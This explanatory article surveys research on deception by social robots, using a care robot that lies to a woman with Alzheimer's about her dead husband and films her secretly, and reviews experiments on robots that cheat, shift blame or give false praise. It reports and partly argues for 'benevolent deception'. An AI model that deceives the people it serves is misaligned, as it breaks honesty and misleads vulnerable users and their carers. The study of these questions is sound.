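# Managing deception by social robots: design strategies and how to limit harm to trust

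## Social robots, deception and trust

Social robots are physical robots that interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. They work as companions, care assistants, tutors and shop staff. Some imitate animals, such as Paro, a fur-covered robot seal used in therapy to comfort older people. Robot deception occurs when a robot's words, looks or behaviour give a person a false belief. It can be as slight as a cheerful greeting from a machine that feels nothing, or as serious as a camera that users are not told about. Some roboticists think a robot needs to deceive a little to get along with people, much as people flatter one another and spare each other's feelings. Critics fear that deception leads people to trust machines that do not deserve it. The practical problem is how to keep its occasional benefits while limiting the damage to trust.

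### One care robot, three deceptions

Suppose a robot helps care for Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and lives at home. Maria asks when her husband Steven will be back. The robot has a record that Steven died about three years ago, but it answers that he will be home soon. When Maria thanks it, the robot smiles and says it is happy to spend the evening with her, though it has no feelings. It is also filming the room, and nobody has told her. This example draws on three stories that Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers to judge in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, each with a different robot. One lies about Steven, a housekeeper secretly films a guest, and a shop worker complains of soreness.

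The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), sorts such cases by what the misleading signal is about. External state deception misleads a person about the world outside the robot, as the answer about Steven does. Superficial state deception signals a feeling or capacity that the robot lacks, such as pleasure in Maria's company. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or purpose that the robot has, here the recording of video. Danaher takes an example from a 2017 paper by Kaminski and colleagues, in which a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. If its eyes work, this robot hides one capacity without faking another, whereas a robot that appears to look at people but cannot see is only faking one.

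On the general account underlying all three kinds, a robot deceives when it uses a signal (speech or a humanlike cue), the signal violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's own or a third party's. Literal falsehood is the most common way to violate an expectation, but a true statement can do it too. If the robot answered Maria's question by saying, correctly, that Steven always loved the garden, it might still leave her waiting for him.

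Danaher goes on to argue that superficial state deception is mostly not deception. Nobody can inspect another person's feelings directly, so behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of them, and Danaher sees no reason to hold robots to a different standard. On this view, if a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it cares, people are entitled to treat the care as genuine. Painted eyes are not evidence that a robot can see, because a little more observation shows that its gaze does not follow anyone and that it cannot describe what a visitor is wearing. Danaher reserves the charge of betrayal for hidden state deception. The argument is weak for a robot like Maria's because it relies on someone who can gather more evidence and notice inconsistencies, and late-stage Alzheimer's takes away much of that ability. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher is answering, rejects the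 premise and holds that simulated feeling is never feeling.

Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, challenges the division itself, arguing that a robot that signals a trait it lacks also conceals what it really is. A robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and a robot that holds its chin and seems to ponder a question conceals that it could have answered at once. The second example is better because the robot hides a real capacity, so it fits both of Danaher's categories. A lack of empathy is hardly a capacity, so it fits the definition of hidden state deception only loosely. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of experiments in human-robot interaction (HRI) by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, nonetheless sides with Sætra and groups both kinds together as deception about the robot's own states. The distinction is still useful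 in practice, because Maria's family could switch off the camera or tell her about it, but neither step would address the smile.

### What counts as deception

The designers may have given the robot a smile only to make it pleasant. Whether they have deceived Maria depends on an unresolved dispute.

In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) take the narrowest view of deception. They were sceptical about a British principle of robotics that warns against using deceptive designs to exploit vulnerable users. In their view, deception requires someone who intends to create a false belief, and a robot's design deceives only if it leads people to mistake the robot for a real human or animal. Paro therefore deceives nobody in ordinary use, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a live seal. By the same standard, the robot's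 smile does not deceive Maria as long as she does not mistake the robot for a person.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, answer that this standard for deception is too strict, since people rarely mistake a robot for a living thing for long. They focus on the person who ends up with a false belief. A viceroy butterfly fools birds because it looks like the inedible monarch, though no one designed it to. Toymakers sell baby dolls for children, but some people with dementia come to believe that a doll is a real baby, try to feed it and offer it their own bed. On their account, someone who believes that a robot cares about them is likewise deceived, whatever its makers intended. Sharkey and Sharkey judge such deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, and do not conclude that all of it is wrong.

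The butterfly example shows that people use the word "deception" even where there is no intention, but it leaves open whether a designer is to blame for a belief they never meant to cause. The wider definition, which includes unintended deception, is still more useful for protecting trust, because a false belief about a robot misdirects trust however it arose. Intent matters when someone has to answer for the result, and "deliberate deception" is the plain name for those cases. Some research needs the narrower focus. Wagner and Arkin (2009) concentrated on the deceiver because they were developing an algorithm to recognise situations that justify a robot's deception, and Esposito and colleagues restricted their review to deliberately programmed behaviour.

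Recent work has not settled what counts as deception by a robot. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) counts humanlike design as deception, intended or not, once it extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency or selfhood. But it also defines deception in general as a deliberate act, which is hard to reconcile with including unintended cases. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of studies, takes a more workable approach. It examines both which design cues could disguise a robot's artificial nature and which reactions indicate that a patient has formed a false belief. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, because a lifelike robot seal may fool no one in a given ward, while a patient may take a crude doll for a baby.

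*Robot Dilemmas*, by Redmalm and colleagues, describes dementia care workers who must decide whether to correct a patient who mistakes a robot for something else. Correcting the patient can call their competence into question and defeat the purpose of the robot, but playing along is lying. Either choice can harm the relationship between patient and carer.

### Reacting to a machine as if it were alive

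Many people who know they are facing a machine still respond to it as a companion. Sætra distinguishes between full and partial deception. Full deception occurs when a person believes, both consciously and subconsciously, that a robot is something else, such as a human or an animal. This is close to Sorell and Draper's standard for deception. Partial deception occurs when a person understands what the machine is but cannot help reacting to it as if it were alive. In an earlier paper, *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, Sætra gives the example of people who know that a machine is not alive but still hesitate to hurt it or begin to care for it.

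Partial deception may not involve a false belief at all. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, two philosophers whose work Danaher discusses, think humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions directly, without requiring any belief about the robot's inner life. A person can also enjoy a robot as an audience enjoys a magic show. Sætra replies that an audience chooses to suspend its disbelief, whereas these reactions are involuntary and often go unnoticed. Partial deception is best treated as a borderline case. Even if people hold no false belief that they would put into words, their reactions can affect how much they confide in the robot or how readily they follow its suggestions.

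Partial deception also limits what disclosure can achieve. Babel and colleagues rank humanlike design on four levels, from level 0, a machine that makes no claim to be humanlike, to level 3, a machine that claims emotions and a self. Level 1 is a robot that looks or moves somewhat like a person but reminds users that it is "just a robot". They still class it as deceptive, though openly so, because its humanlike features still prompt human responses after the reminder.

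### Target, beneficiary and method

Danaher sorts deceptions by their content and Sætra by their effect. An older scheme deals with their purpose. Shim (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI*, a paper that grew out of work with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, set out to supply the definitions that the field then lacked. Shim and Arkin's taxonomy has three dimensions:

- whom the robot deceives, a human or a non-human such as another robot or an animal;
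- for whose benefit, the deceiver's own ("self-oriented") or that of the one deceived ("other-oriented");
- by what method, physical (through the robot's body or appearance) or behavioural (through what it does).

Two options on each of the three dimensions give eight types. A soft robot that changes colour to match its background uses physical deception for its own benefit. A rehabilitation robot that shows patients a figure lower than the force they are exerting, so that they push harder, uses behavioural deception on a human for that human's benefit. This last type is most often at issue in care. Deception meant to benefit the person deceived is more plainly called "benevolent deception".

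The lie to Maria does not fit a scheme with only two categories of benefit, because it helps both her and the people who run her care. It spares her the news of Steven's death, which she would hear as if for the first time. It also makes life easier for them. In the story that Rosero and colleagues wrote, Maria will ask again if the robot ignores her, and consulting her doctor each time is not feasible. Danaher suggests looking for the person whose motives the robot's signals serve, as in the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, where one man woos a woman with another man's letters. Sætra goes further and holds that a robot cannot itself deceive because it is a tool, and that some human who made, sold or deployed it is always responsible.

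### Trust and how researchers measure it

Trusting a robot to do a job well differs from trusting it to be honest. Performance trust is confidence that a robot is reliable and competent. Moral trust is confidence that the robot or the people behind it are honest and well-meaning. In *Trust*, a survey of experiments from 2018 and 2019, Law and Scheutz (2019) similarly distinguished performance-based from relation-based trust. Maria could have good reason to rely on the robot's medication reminders but no reason to believe what it tells her about Steven.

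The questionnaire that best fits this distinction is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT). Malle and Ullman (2023) report in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* that, in one of the studies behind the current version, 92 people sorted 41 words about trust into groups of their own choosing, and the groups fell into five clusters. Two concern performance trust (reliable and competent) and three concern moral trust (ethical, transparent and benevolent). Each cluster has four items, making 20 in all. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used the questionnaire with a small humanoid robot, lists the items, including "dependable" and "consistent" for reliability, "sincere" and "candid" for transparency, and "kind" and "considerate" for benevolence. People rate the robot from 0 to 7 on each word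 or tick "Does Not Fit", an option they use more for simple robots, especially on the moral items.

A kind lie ought to raise some of these moral scores and lower others. Someone who discovers the lie may think the robot more considerate but less candid, so the average over all the moral items could show no change. It is uncertain whether the questionnaire would detect this. Malle and Ullman report that subscale scores tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5, and that statistical analysis usually finds only the two broad factors. However, when Ullman gave people new information about an agent's kindness, the benevolence score changed more than the others.

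The two broad factors, moral trust and performance trust, can diverge. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a hidden operator controlled a 32-centimetre humanoid robot, and volunteers filled in the MDMT after each part of a session. After a staged breach of trust, moral trust fell clearly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But technical faults had cut the sample from 24 people to 14, and with so few participants, a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that performance trust held steady.

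Trust games, which come from experimental economics, measure how much people will risk on a robot, rather than what they say about it in a questionnaire. In a common version, a player receives a sum of money, say 10 euros, and may send any part of it, *x*, to a robot partner. The experimenter triples what the player sends, and the robot returns an amount *y*. The player finishes with 10 − *x* + *y*, so sending money pays off only if *y* is larger than *x*, and *x* is the measure of trust. This measure is easy to compare across groups but hard to interpret. A cautious player may send little to a robot they think is honest, and a low *x* does not distinguish doubts about the robot's honesty from doubts about its programming. A high *x* does not imply that the partner has always told the truth either. Sætra cites work by Levine and Schweitzer, who found that well-meant lies can increase trust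 in certain games.

Experimenters can also look at whether people follow a robot's advice. For any of these measures, it matters most whether the person answering was the one deceived. Esposito and colleagues included only studies that measured effects on people the robot had itself misled, and by early 2024 they had found 16. Someone who reads about Maria and approves of the lie is giving an opinion about a story, which is weak evidence of how far they would trust a robot after catching it in that lie.

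### Why more trust is not always better

A robot that sometimes fails is hazardous if everyone trusts it completely. Calibrated trust matches what a robot can and will do, and overtrust exceeds it. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) says that people with too little trust usually leave a useful robot idle, while people with too much usually misuse it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues against efforts that only increase trust, but concedes that calibrating trust requires measuring it and that most tools for doing so depend on the context.

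An online experiment on medication shows how overtrust might look at home. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a family healthcare robot tells its user to take a medicine at 4 pm, while the user remembers 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one. In some versions, the robot explained itself and showed its records. This did not significantly affect which time people chose, but it did affect whom they blamed. Half of those who saw the robot that did not explain itself thought the user had misremembered, compared with about a fifth of those who saw it explain itself. The people who saw the explanation more often suspected that someone else had changed the schedule.

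The participants were judging a stranger's memory in a video, and nothing established which time was correct, so agreeing with the robot was not in itself a mistake. More worryingly, people often followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else. Anyone with access to the family's account could give such a robot a false time, which it would repeat in its usual helpful voice.

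Deception that works leaves trust intact. If Maria never learns about the camera, she may go on rating the robot as sincere and considerate, and her high score will reflect how well the camera was concealed. If she finds out and trusts the robot less, her trust may be better calibrated than before. A strategy for managing deception therefore cannot be judged only by whether people still trust the robot afterwards. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends calibrating trust by showing overtrusting users when the robot may fail and doubtful users what it can do. That advice mainly concerns competence, but moral trust needs calibrating too, so that people do not believe a robot is more honest than it is.

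Proposals for managing deception by social robots fall into five strategies. Bounded use limits deception to certain kinds, people and settings. Disclosure tells people what the robot is, what it can do, who controls it or that it has misled them. Honest design cues use the robot's appearance and manner to keep people from expecting more than it can deliver, and may include signals that let them notice a deception. Trust repair uses an apology, explanation, denial or promise to restore trust after people discover that a robot has misled them. Oversight makes people or institutions responsible for authorising, recording, reviewing and stopping a robot's deception.

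## What deception does to trust when people notice it

Suppose Maria's daughter discovers that the care robot has been filming her mother. She may stop believing anything that robot tells her, and she may also become wary of other robots or of the company that made this one. While the camera went unnoticed, the family overtrusted the robot and may have discussed Maria's money in front of it. These three harms are separate, but a single discovery can end the overtrust and cause both losses of trust. Most experiments have measured only how people respond to the robot that deceived them.

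### Sixteen experiments and their limits

The main evidence is the review by Esposito and colleagues. They searched two databases of research papers, screened 291 records after removing duplicates, and kept 16 studies published between 2010 and 2023. They included only experiments that explicitly described the robot's behaviour as deceptive, which leaves out much research on humanlike design.

The 16 studies had 2,663 participants in total, but 1,565 of them were in one study. That study examined whether people blame a robot less when it explains its actions by what it "wanted", and the review lists no specific statistical tests for it. Three of the other studies had only 14 participants each.

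Esposito and colleagues decided not to pool the results into a single estimate with a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different things. For trust alone, they listed seven kinds of measure, including the MDMT, the tokens people handed over in a trust game and whether people accepted a robot's hints. Nobody can therefore say how much a typical lie reduces trust. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, and thought its worst weakness was that studies defined their outcomes inconsistently and sometimes ambiguously. They also warned that experiments in which deception made no difference are less likely to be published.

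Experimenters have tested hidden state deception less than other kinds, which is another gap that matters to Maria's family. Most of the robots in these studies lied or gave misleading cues, and few concealed anything. The nearest case is a 2010 experiment by Terada and Ito, in which a robot moved slowly at first and then much faster than the 20 participants expected, which made them feel outwitted. None of the 16 studies involved a hidden camera.

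Trust usually fell when people could notice the deception. It fell after robots took misleading paths towards a target, and after people in a driving simulation learned that a robot had lied to them about police. The main exception is an exercise study in which a robot that said it was pleased to meet people scored higher for credibility than a neutral one, but most participants found that robot acceptable or did not think it deceptive.

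### Lost trust in one robot

In *It's not my fault!* (2017), Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb had a humanoid robot deny its mistake and blame the person working with it. Their 14 participants, aged 18 to 30, also played a trust game with the robot. Esposito and colleagues report that people gave the robot significantly fewer tokens after it had shifted the blame, and rated it less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible. Its scores for intelligence and human likeness did not change significantly, so the damage was mostly to moral trust.

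That sample of fourteen people was very small, and the robot both lied and accused its partner. *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021), a larger experiment with sixty people, helps to separate the effects of lying and accusing. Each person played a counting game alongside Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a contest against other teams that was rigged so that every pair came sixth. A screen showed which partner had scored worse, and Pepper then blamed either itself or the human, rightly or wrongly. People rated the robot more favourably when it blamed itself, and the effect seemed strongest when the self-blame was false.

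Pepper falsely blamed itself without losing its partner's goodwill, though participants may have taken the statement for politeness or a simple error. Even so, the robot in the 2017 experiment probably lost trust more for blaming its partner than for saying something untrue.

Misleading advice can make a robot seem less competent. Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi, two of the three reviewers, published an experiment in 2023 in which 37 people played a memory card game with a robot's help. Players who received wrong hints rated the robot as less reliable and had less faith in its capabilities than players in the honest condition. Wrong hints were also associated with less willingness to accept later ones. Because the wrong hints helped neither the robot nor the player, players had little reason to suspect a motive, and a robot with a poor memory would have looked the same. The experiment is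 therefore good evidence about performance trust but weak evidence about moral trust. Players who stopped following bad hints were calibrating their trust correctly.

How a robot cheats partly determines whether people see a lie or a fault. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati had 73 university students play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant. The robot played 20 honest rounds with one group. With another, it sometimes announced the wrong result (on three rounds, according to Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*). With the third, it changed its hand after seeing the student's move.

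Students who saw the robot change its hand called it cheating and described it with active verbs, as something the robot meant to do. Those who heard it announce a wrong result more often blamed a mistake or a design flaw. Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging than fair play, but students judged the robot's character more harshly when it plainly cheated. Designers can therefore learn little about trust from engagement. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) also notes that evidence of such benefits comes mostly from games.

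A care robot's lies would mostly be spoken. If people react as these students did, a relative who overhears a false answer may report a fault and never suspect that someone programmed the robot to lie. The robot would then keep its reputation for honesty but seem less competent, and the family would look for the wrong problem.

In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) found little sign that people forgive a robot for cheating more readily than they forgive a person. They showed 179 people videos of the board game Battleship in which one player, either a man or a small humanoid robot, played fairly in one clip and cheated in the other by moving a ship out of the line of fire. On a seven-point scale that combined fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, the robot's average fell from 5.63 to 2.36 when it cheated. The man's fell from 5.38 to 1.88, and the two drops did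 not differ significantly. But the viewers had not been cheated themselves, and a large drop was almost guaranteed because the scale measures honesty and fairness directly.

### A referee that lied to be kind

*A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* (Vazquez, May and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that refereed games of whack-a-mole, in which players race to hit a target, for 24 university students. In honest mode, the robot announced the real winner of each round. In balancing mode, it gave the round to whoever had lost most among the players who responded within a short window, which was half a second in one version and a full second in the other. The experimenters hoped that sharing out the wins would keep people playing longer and with more interest.

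Players struggled to tell the modes apart, but the order of the modes affected their trust, which the experimenters measured through ratings of honesty and reliability. Trust fell when the robot switched from honest refereeing to balancing and rose when it switched the other way. Suspicion grew after the switch to balancing, but there was no matching change after the switch to honest refereeing. More suspicious players also tended to think the robot was malfunctioning.

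Perhaps an honest start made odd decisions easier to notice by giving players something to compare them with. If the same holds outside games, care robots are in the worse position, since a robot would normally have answered honestly for weeks before its first lie. But only 24 students were split between the different orders of play, and students in the same game saw the same decisions, so their ratings were not fully independent.

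After the game, the experimenters told the players about the balancing. On the whole, learning about the lie did not make them less willing to play again. Some liked the idea, especially those who thought they had slow reactions, while others lost interest because it seemed unfair. Players also accepted lying by this robot more readily than lying by robots in general.

People who enjoy or keep using a robot after noticing its deception do not necessarily still trust it. They can enjoy another round with a referee they no longer believe, because nothing depends on the score. Maria's daughter has much more at stake when she decides whether to believe a robot's report that her mother has taken her pills. Even so, she might keep using the robot without trusting it, because she has no other help in the evenings.

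### Lost trust in robots and their makers

Distrust does more harm when people extend it to robots that have not deceived anyone. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) tested whether distrust spreads this way, using two robots that resembled desk lamps and could communicate only by moving. The 48 participants (average age 23) played ten rounds of "Find the Lady" on a tablet, betting chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. One robot, the Dealer, appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. The other, the Advisor, recommended a card by pressing a button.

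The Advisor was right every time for half the participants. For the other 24, it was right nine times and then wrong in the last round, a double-or-nothing bet, so they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the cheerful movement they used to celebrate a win.

Sixteen of these 24 people said in interviews that the robots had worked together to deceive them, and only two called the wrong tip a mistake. The 24 also scored higher than the others on all three parts of a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots in general. The differences were clear for attitudes to interacting with robots and to robots' influence on society (both p < 0.001), and weaker for emotion in such interactions (p = 0.03). In the interviews, 15 of the 20 who talked about robots in general were negative, compared with one of 22 in the group that had received only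 good advice. One participant planned to remember "I might get played" next time.

The deceived group rated the Advisor as less competent, whereas Ullman's viewers had rated the cheating robot as slightly more intelligent than the honest one. The deceived group also rated the Advisor as less warm, but the evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Heimann Saadon and colleagues give p = 0.05 for a *t* value of 1.8 with 46 degrees of freedom, but the usual two-sided test gives about 0.08. The two strongest results on general attitudes do not have this problem.

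A bigger difficulty is that the deceived group also lost everything at the end, while the other group had reliable advice throughout and won. Some of the winners said the session had raised their trust in robots, which would widen the gap between the groups even if nobody in the deceived group had become more hostile. A third group that lost the same coins to an innocent error, with no celebration afterwards, would have helped to separate the effect of losing from the effect of being deceived. Losing alone does not easily explain the talk of betrayal in the interviews, though the robots' joint celebration may have prompted much of it. Participants also answered straight after the game, and the experimenters accept that the change in attitude may be temporary.

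Researchers know even less about trust in the people behind a robot. None of the trust measures that Esposito and colleagues list covers trust in a manufacturer or a care provider. If Sætra is right that some human is always responsible for a robot's deception, Maria's daughter has more reason to distrust the company than the machine. She could then reasonably refuse that company's other products, but refusing all robots would penalise honest makers for another company's hidden camera. Researchers could test whether people refuse only the deceptive company's robots or all robots by offering them a second robot, from either the same company or a different one, after they discover a deception.

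### Could deceptive robots weaken trust between people?

Sætra fears that the damage will not stop at robots. The argument has five steps:

1. People normally expect others to tell the truth, and cooperation depends on this expectation.
2. Social robots trigger the same social responses, so people extend some of this trust to them.
3. People who discover that a robot has deceived them become less ready to trust.
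4. Their distrust spreads from robots to other people.
5. If this happens often enough, distrust becomes normal and the habits that support cooperation decay.

The starting premise is that people believe others unless they have a good reason not to. It comes from research on human communication, including the psychologist Timothy Levine's "truth-default theory". The experiments on deceptive robots mostly assume this premise and do not test it. Sætra acknowledges that trust varies a great deal between cultures and is writing mainly about modern Western societies.

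The idea that robots trigger social responses has better direct support. Heimann Saadon's participants accused two silent desk lamps of scheming, which would make little sense if they had seen the lamps purely as equipment. The participants were reacting socially to deception, but a person can react socially to a robot without trusting it as they would a stranger.

Experimenters have tested the third step most often, and it holds up reasonably well within a single session. Wijnen's participants handed over fewer tokens, and Rossi and Rossi's became less willing to take hints. But Sætra worries about repeated deception, and there is little evidence about its effects. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) showed 51 people the same misleading robot movements several times. The participants learned to see through an exaggerated feint, but they remained unsure what to expect when the robot mixed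 honest and misleading movements. This suggests that people learn a robot's tricks, but it doesn't show whether their trust keeps falling with each new deception, levels off or recovers.

Sætra's argument depends most on the fourth step, in which distrust spreads from robots to people. *Scammed By Robots* offers some evidence that distrust spreads from one robot to robots in general, but none of the 16 studies in the review tested whether it spreads to people, which Sætra calls a subject for future research. The closest robot experiment is an earlier one by Erel and colleagues, described by Heimann Saadon and colleagues. After two robots left people out of a game, those people complied more with another human. Treatment by robots can therefore affect how people later deal with each other. But the experiment tested exclusion, not deception, and greater compliance is the opposite of the suspicion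 that Sætra predicts.

Experimental economists similarly worry that volunteers deceived by one researcher will stop believing other researchers. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, the experimenters deceived some participants, told them so, and then invited them to a later study. Deception changed who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they played. The deceivers were human, so the result supports Sætra's argument only by analogy. It also suggests that robot studies that follow only continuing users may underestimate the damage, because the people who mind deception most may stay away afterwards.

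Two of Sætra's own examples suggest that distrust can stay within limits. A partner who always praises one's clothes loses credibility as a judge of clothes, but not as a partner. In some markets, buyers expect sellers to exaggerate prices and do not feel betrayed. People might likewise learn to discount what robots say and still trust their neighbours. But Sætra also cites the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who writes that when established institutions become corrupt, people grow suspicious of strangers and even of their own families. How far distrust spreads depends largely on whether a deceptive robot is more like a flattering partner or a corrupt institution. A companion robot in one home is closer to the partner, while robots that staffed reception desks, clinics and schools would be closer to the institution because people would have to rely on them for everyday needs.

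Nobody has tested the final step, and doing so would take years of observation across whole communities. Sætra adds a slower route that does not require anyone to discover a deception. If robots exploit people's responses to friendly cues, those who respond least are the hardest to exploit, and over time this could favour colder and less cooperative people. This is speculation about cultural and evolutionary change that no laboratory experiment could confirm. The fourth step is much easier to test. Experimenters could have a robot deceive people, tell them about it, and then measure how much money they entrust to a human stranger.

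### Overtrust before and after discovery

Overtrust can do harm without anyone's trust falling. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that grew out of a 2020 workshop, describes experiments in which robots took advantage of people's confidence. In one, by Aroyo and other colleagues, a robot used con artists' techniques and got participants to reveal sensitive personal information, go along with its suggestions and gamble money. In another, by Booth and colleagues, a robot got into a restricted building by following people through the door. The harm in such cases is what people gave away, and asking them how much they trusted the robot would not reveal it.

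People can continue to overtrust a robot after noticing that something is wrong. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues, described in the same agenda, a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or leaking information. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but were no less willing to do what it asked. Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency and found that people tended to follow a robot that had already malfunctioned in front of them, even though emergency signs pointed elsewhere. These robots were faulty, not dishonest, and people in a laboratory may assume that the experimenter will keep them safe. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a low trust score as protection. Maria's daughter might tell a researcher that she no longer trusts the robot and still act on its reminders the next morning.

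Rossi and Rossi's card players, by contrast, became less willing to accept hints when the hints were wrong. One likely reason is that players see at once whether a hint was good. People who follow a robot towards an exit, or give it private information, may not learn the result until it is too late to act differently.

People can also overtrust a robot without being careless. In *Scammed By Robots*, only one person in each group tested the Advisor's recommendations. By the last round the robot had been right all nine times, so following it again was reasonable given the evidence participants had. Paying closer attention to its record would not have helped, because an honest adviser and one about to mislead them could have had the same record.

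## Deceiving a user for the user's own benefit

Maria's daughter might forgive the lie about Steven more readily than the hidden camera, because the lie spared her mother some grief. A deception counts as benevolent if it is meant to benefit the person deceived, even if it ends up doing harm. Doctors deceived patients in this way long before social robots existed. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, which reports a field study with older adults, gives the placebo as its example. In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) describe a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home. Residents with Alzheimer's disease who set off for home wait there, which keeps them from wandering further.

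### Tact, silence, play and profit

A robot can be kind without deceiving anyone. If someone gets a memory question wrong, a robot can tactfully say "that was a hard one", but cheering as though the answer were right would be deceptive. Many human courtesies fall somewhere in between. The philosopher Alistair Isaac, who wrote a book chapter defending deceptive robots with the computer scientist Will Bridewell, gave Gizmodo an example in 2017: complimenting a colleague's haircut, which makes the colleague feel part of the group whether or not the speaker likes it. Isaac counts this as deception, but of a socially useful kind. One way to tell which courtesies need a justification is to ask whether the person would act differently on learning the truth. Few people would change their hair because a compliment was only polite, but a patient who learned that a robot's praise for an exercise was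 false might do the exercise differently.

A robot can also deceive by withholding information, as when Maria asks about Steven and it changes the subject so that she will keep expecting him. If she does not ask, saying nothing leaves her beliefs unchanged. Meyers (2021), in *Deception and the Clinical Ethicist*, argues that, other things being equal, lies of omission are morally no different from lies of commission. But they may damage trust to different degrees. A daughter who overhears the robot change the subject might take it for tact, whereas "he will be home soon" is untrue.

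Someone who plays a bluffing game with a robot expects it to bluff and has agreed to be fooled. The whack-a-mole players had agreed to a game but not to false results, so the robot referee deceived them when it secretly shared out the wins. The hosts of a surprise party, another of Shim and Arkin's examples, deceive someone who has not agreed to it, but they intend to reveal the truth within hours.

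According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper object to robot deception only when the deceiver manipulates someone for the deceiver's own ends. But many lies benefit both sides, which makes kindness hard to separate from salesmanship. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification by Erat and Gneezy in which an "altruistic white lie" helps the listener at the liar's expense, while a "Pareto white lie" helps both. A companion robot that tells a lonely owner it would miss them may comfort the owner and also help the company renew a subscription. One could test which purpose matters more by asking whether the company would keep the line if it reduced sales.

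### The argument in four premises

The case for a benevolent deception rests on four premises:

1. The deception brings the user a benefit.
2. Honesty would not bring that benefit as well.
3. The user would endorse the deception if they understood it.
4. The benefit exceeds the expected cost of discovery, which is the harm that discovery would do multiplied by its probability.

If all four premises are true, a robot that refuses to deceive leaves the user worse off by the user's own standards. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (2025) relies on something like the second and fourth premises in its principle of "minimally-necessary deception", which allows a care robot to deceive when this is necessary for the person's health or wellbeing and does not cause greater harm.

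### Cheering wrong answers

Shim and Arkin tested whether a robot's false praise could help older people through a tiring exercise. Their 34 participants were aged 58 to 95, and 30 had never interacted with a robot. They sorted pills into weekly organisers, a common exercise for people with Parkinson's disease, while a recording interrupted them with ten memory questions. Each question was a string of letters followed by a request for the third letter from the end. A small humanoid robot responded to each answer with a happy or a disappointed gesture.

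The robot's gestures were always honest for half the participants. With the other half, it started to celebrate wrong answers once someone had made more than two mistakes. The deception consisted only of these false celebrations, which averaged 1.93 per person.

The deceived group reported less frustration (p = 0.044), less time pressure (p = 0.009) and less effort (p = 0.006) on a standard workload questionnaire. They answered an average of 5.33 of the ten questions correctly, compared with 6.6 in the honest group. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.5), but the averages and spreads they print would normally give a p-value well below 0.05, in favour of honest feedback. At least one of those figures is probably wrong. Either way, there is no sign that the deception improved participants' memory for the letters.

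Shim and Arkin think the deceived participants may have felt less burdened because they were more engaged. Or they may have tried less hard. The effort rating measured how hard people had worked, and someone who believes an exercise is going well has less reason to work at it. If the exercise is meant for enjoyment, lower frustration is a real benefit and the first premise holds, but if it is meant to train memory, the false celebrations hid mistakes the person needed to know about. The frustration result is also the weakest of the three, since a p-value of 0.044 is weak evidence when the questionnaire has six ratings to test.

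A lie can work better when its direct effect is the goal of the treatment. The rehabilitation robot that understates patients' force gets them to push harder, which is the goal of the therapy.

The experiment provides little evidence about the second premise because the honest robot was not gentle. It made a sad gesture after every wrong answer, and the deceived group may have been more relaxed partly because they saw fewer of these gestures. The robot already used a neutral gesture when an answer was unclear. A third group could have seen that gesture after every mistake, or been told how they had done only at the end. If this group had been as relaxed as the deceived group, the lie would have been unnecessary.

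Participants also repeated the task with a screen that flashed green or red in place of the robot. They rated the robot's feedback as more trustworthy than the screen's (4.42 against 4.02 out of 5, p = 0.045), and one described "a sense of wanting to please the robot". A robot's false praise may therefore comfort people more than a false green light, but it also puts more trust at risk. Shim and Arkin do not report measuring trust after people learned about the false feedback. No one lost money by believing it, because the experimenters paid everyone the maximum after saying that payment would depend on performance.

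### A robot that claims to enjoy your company

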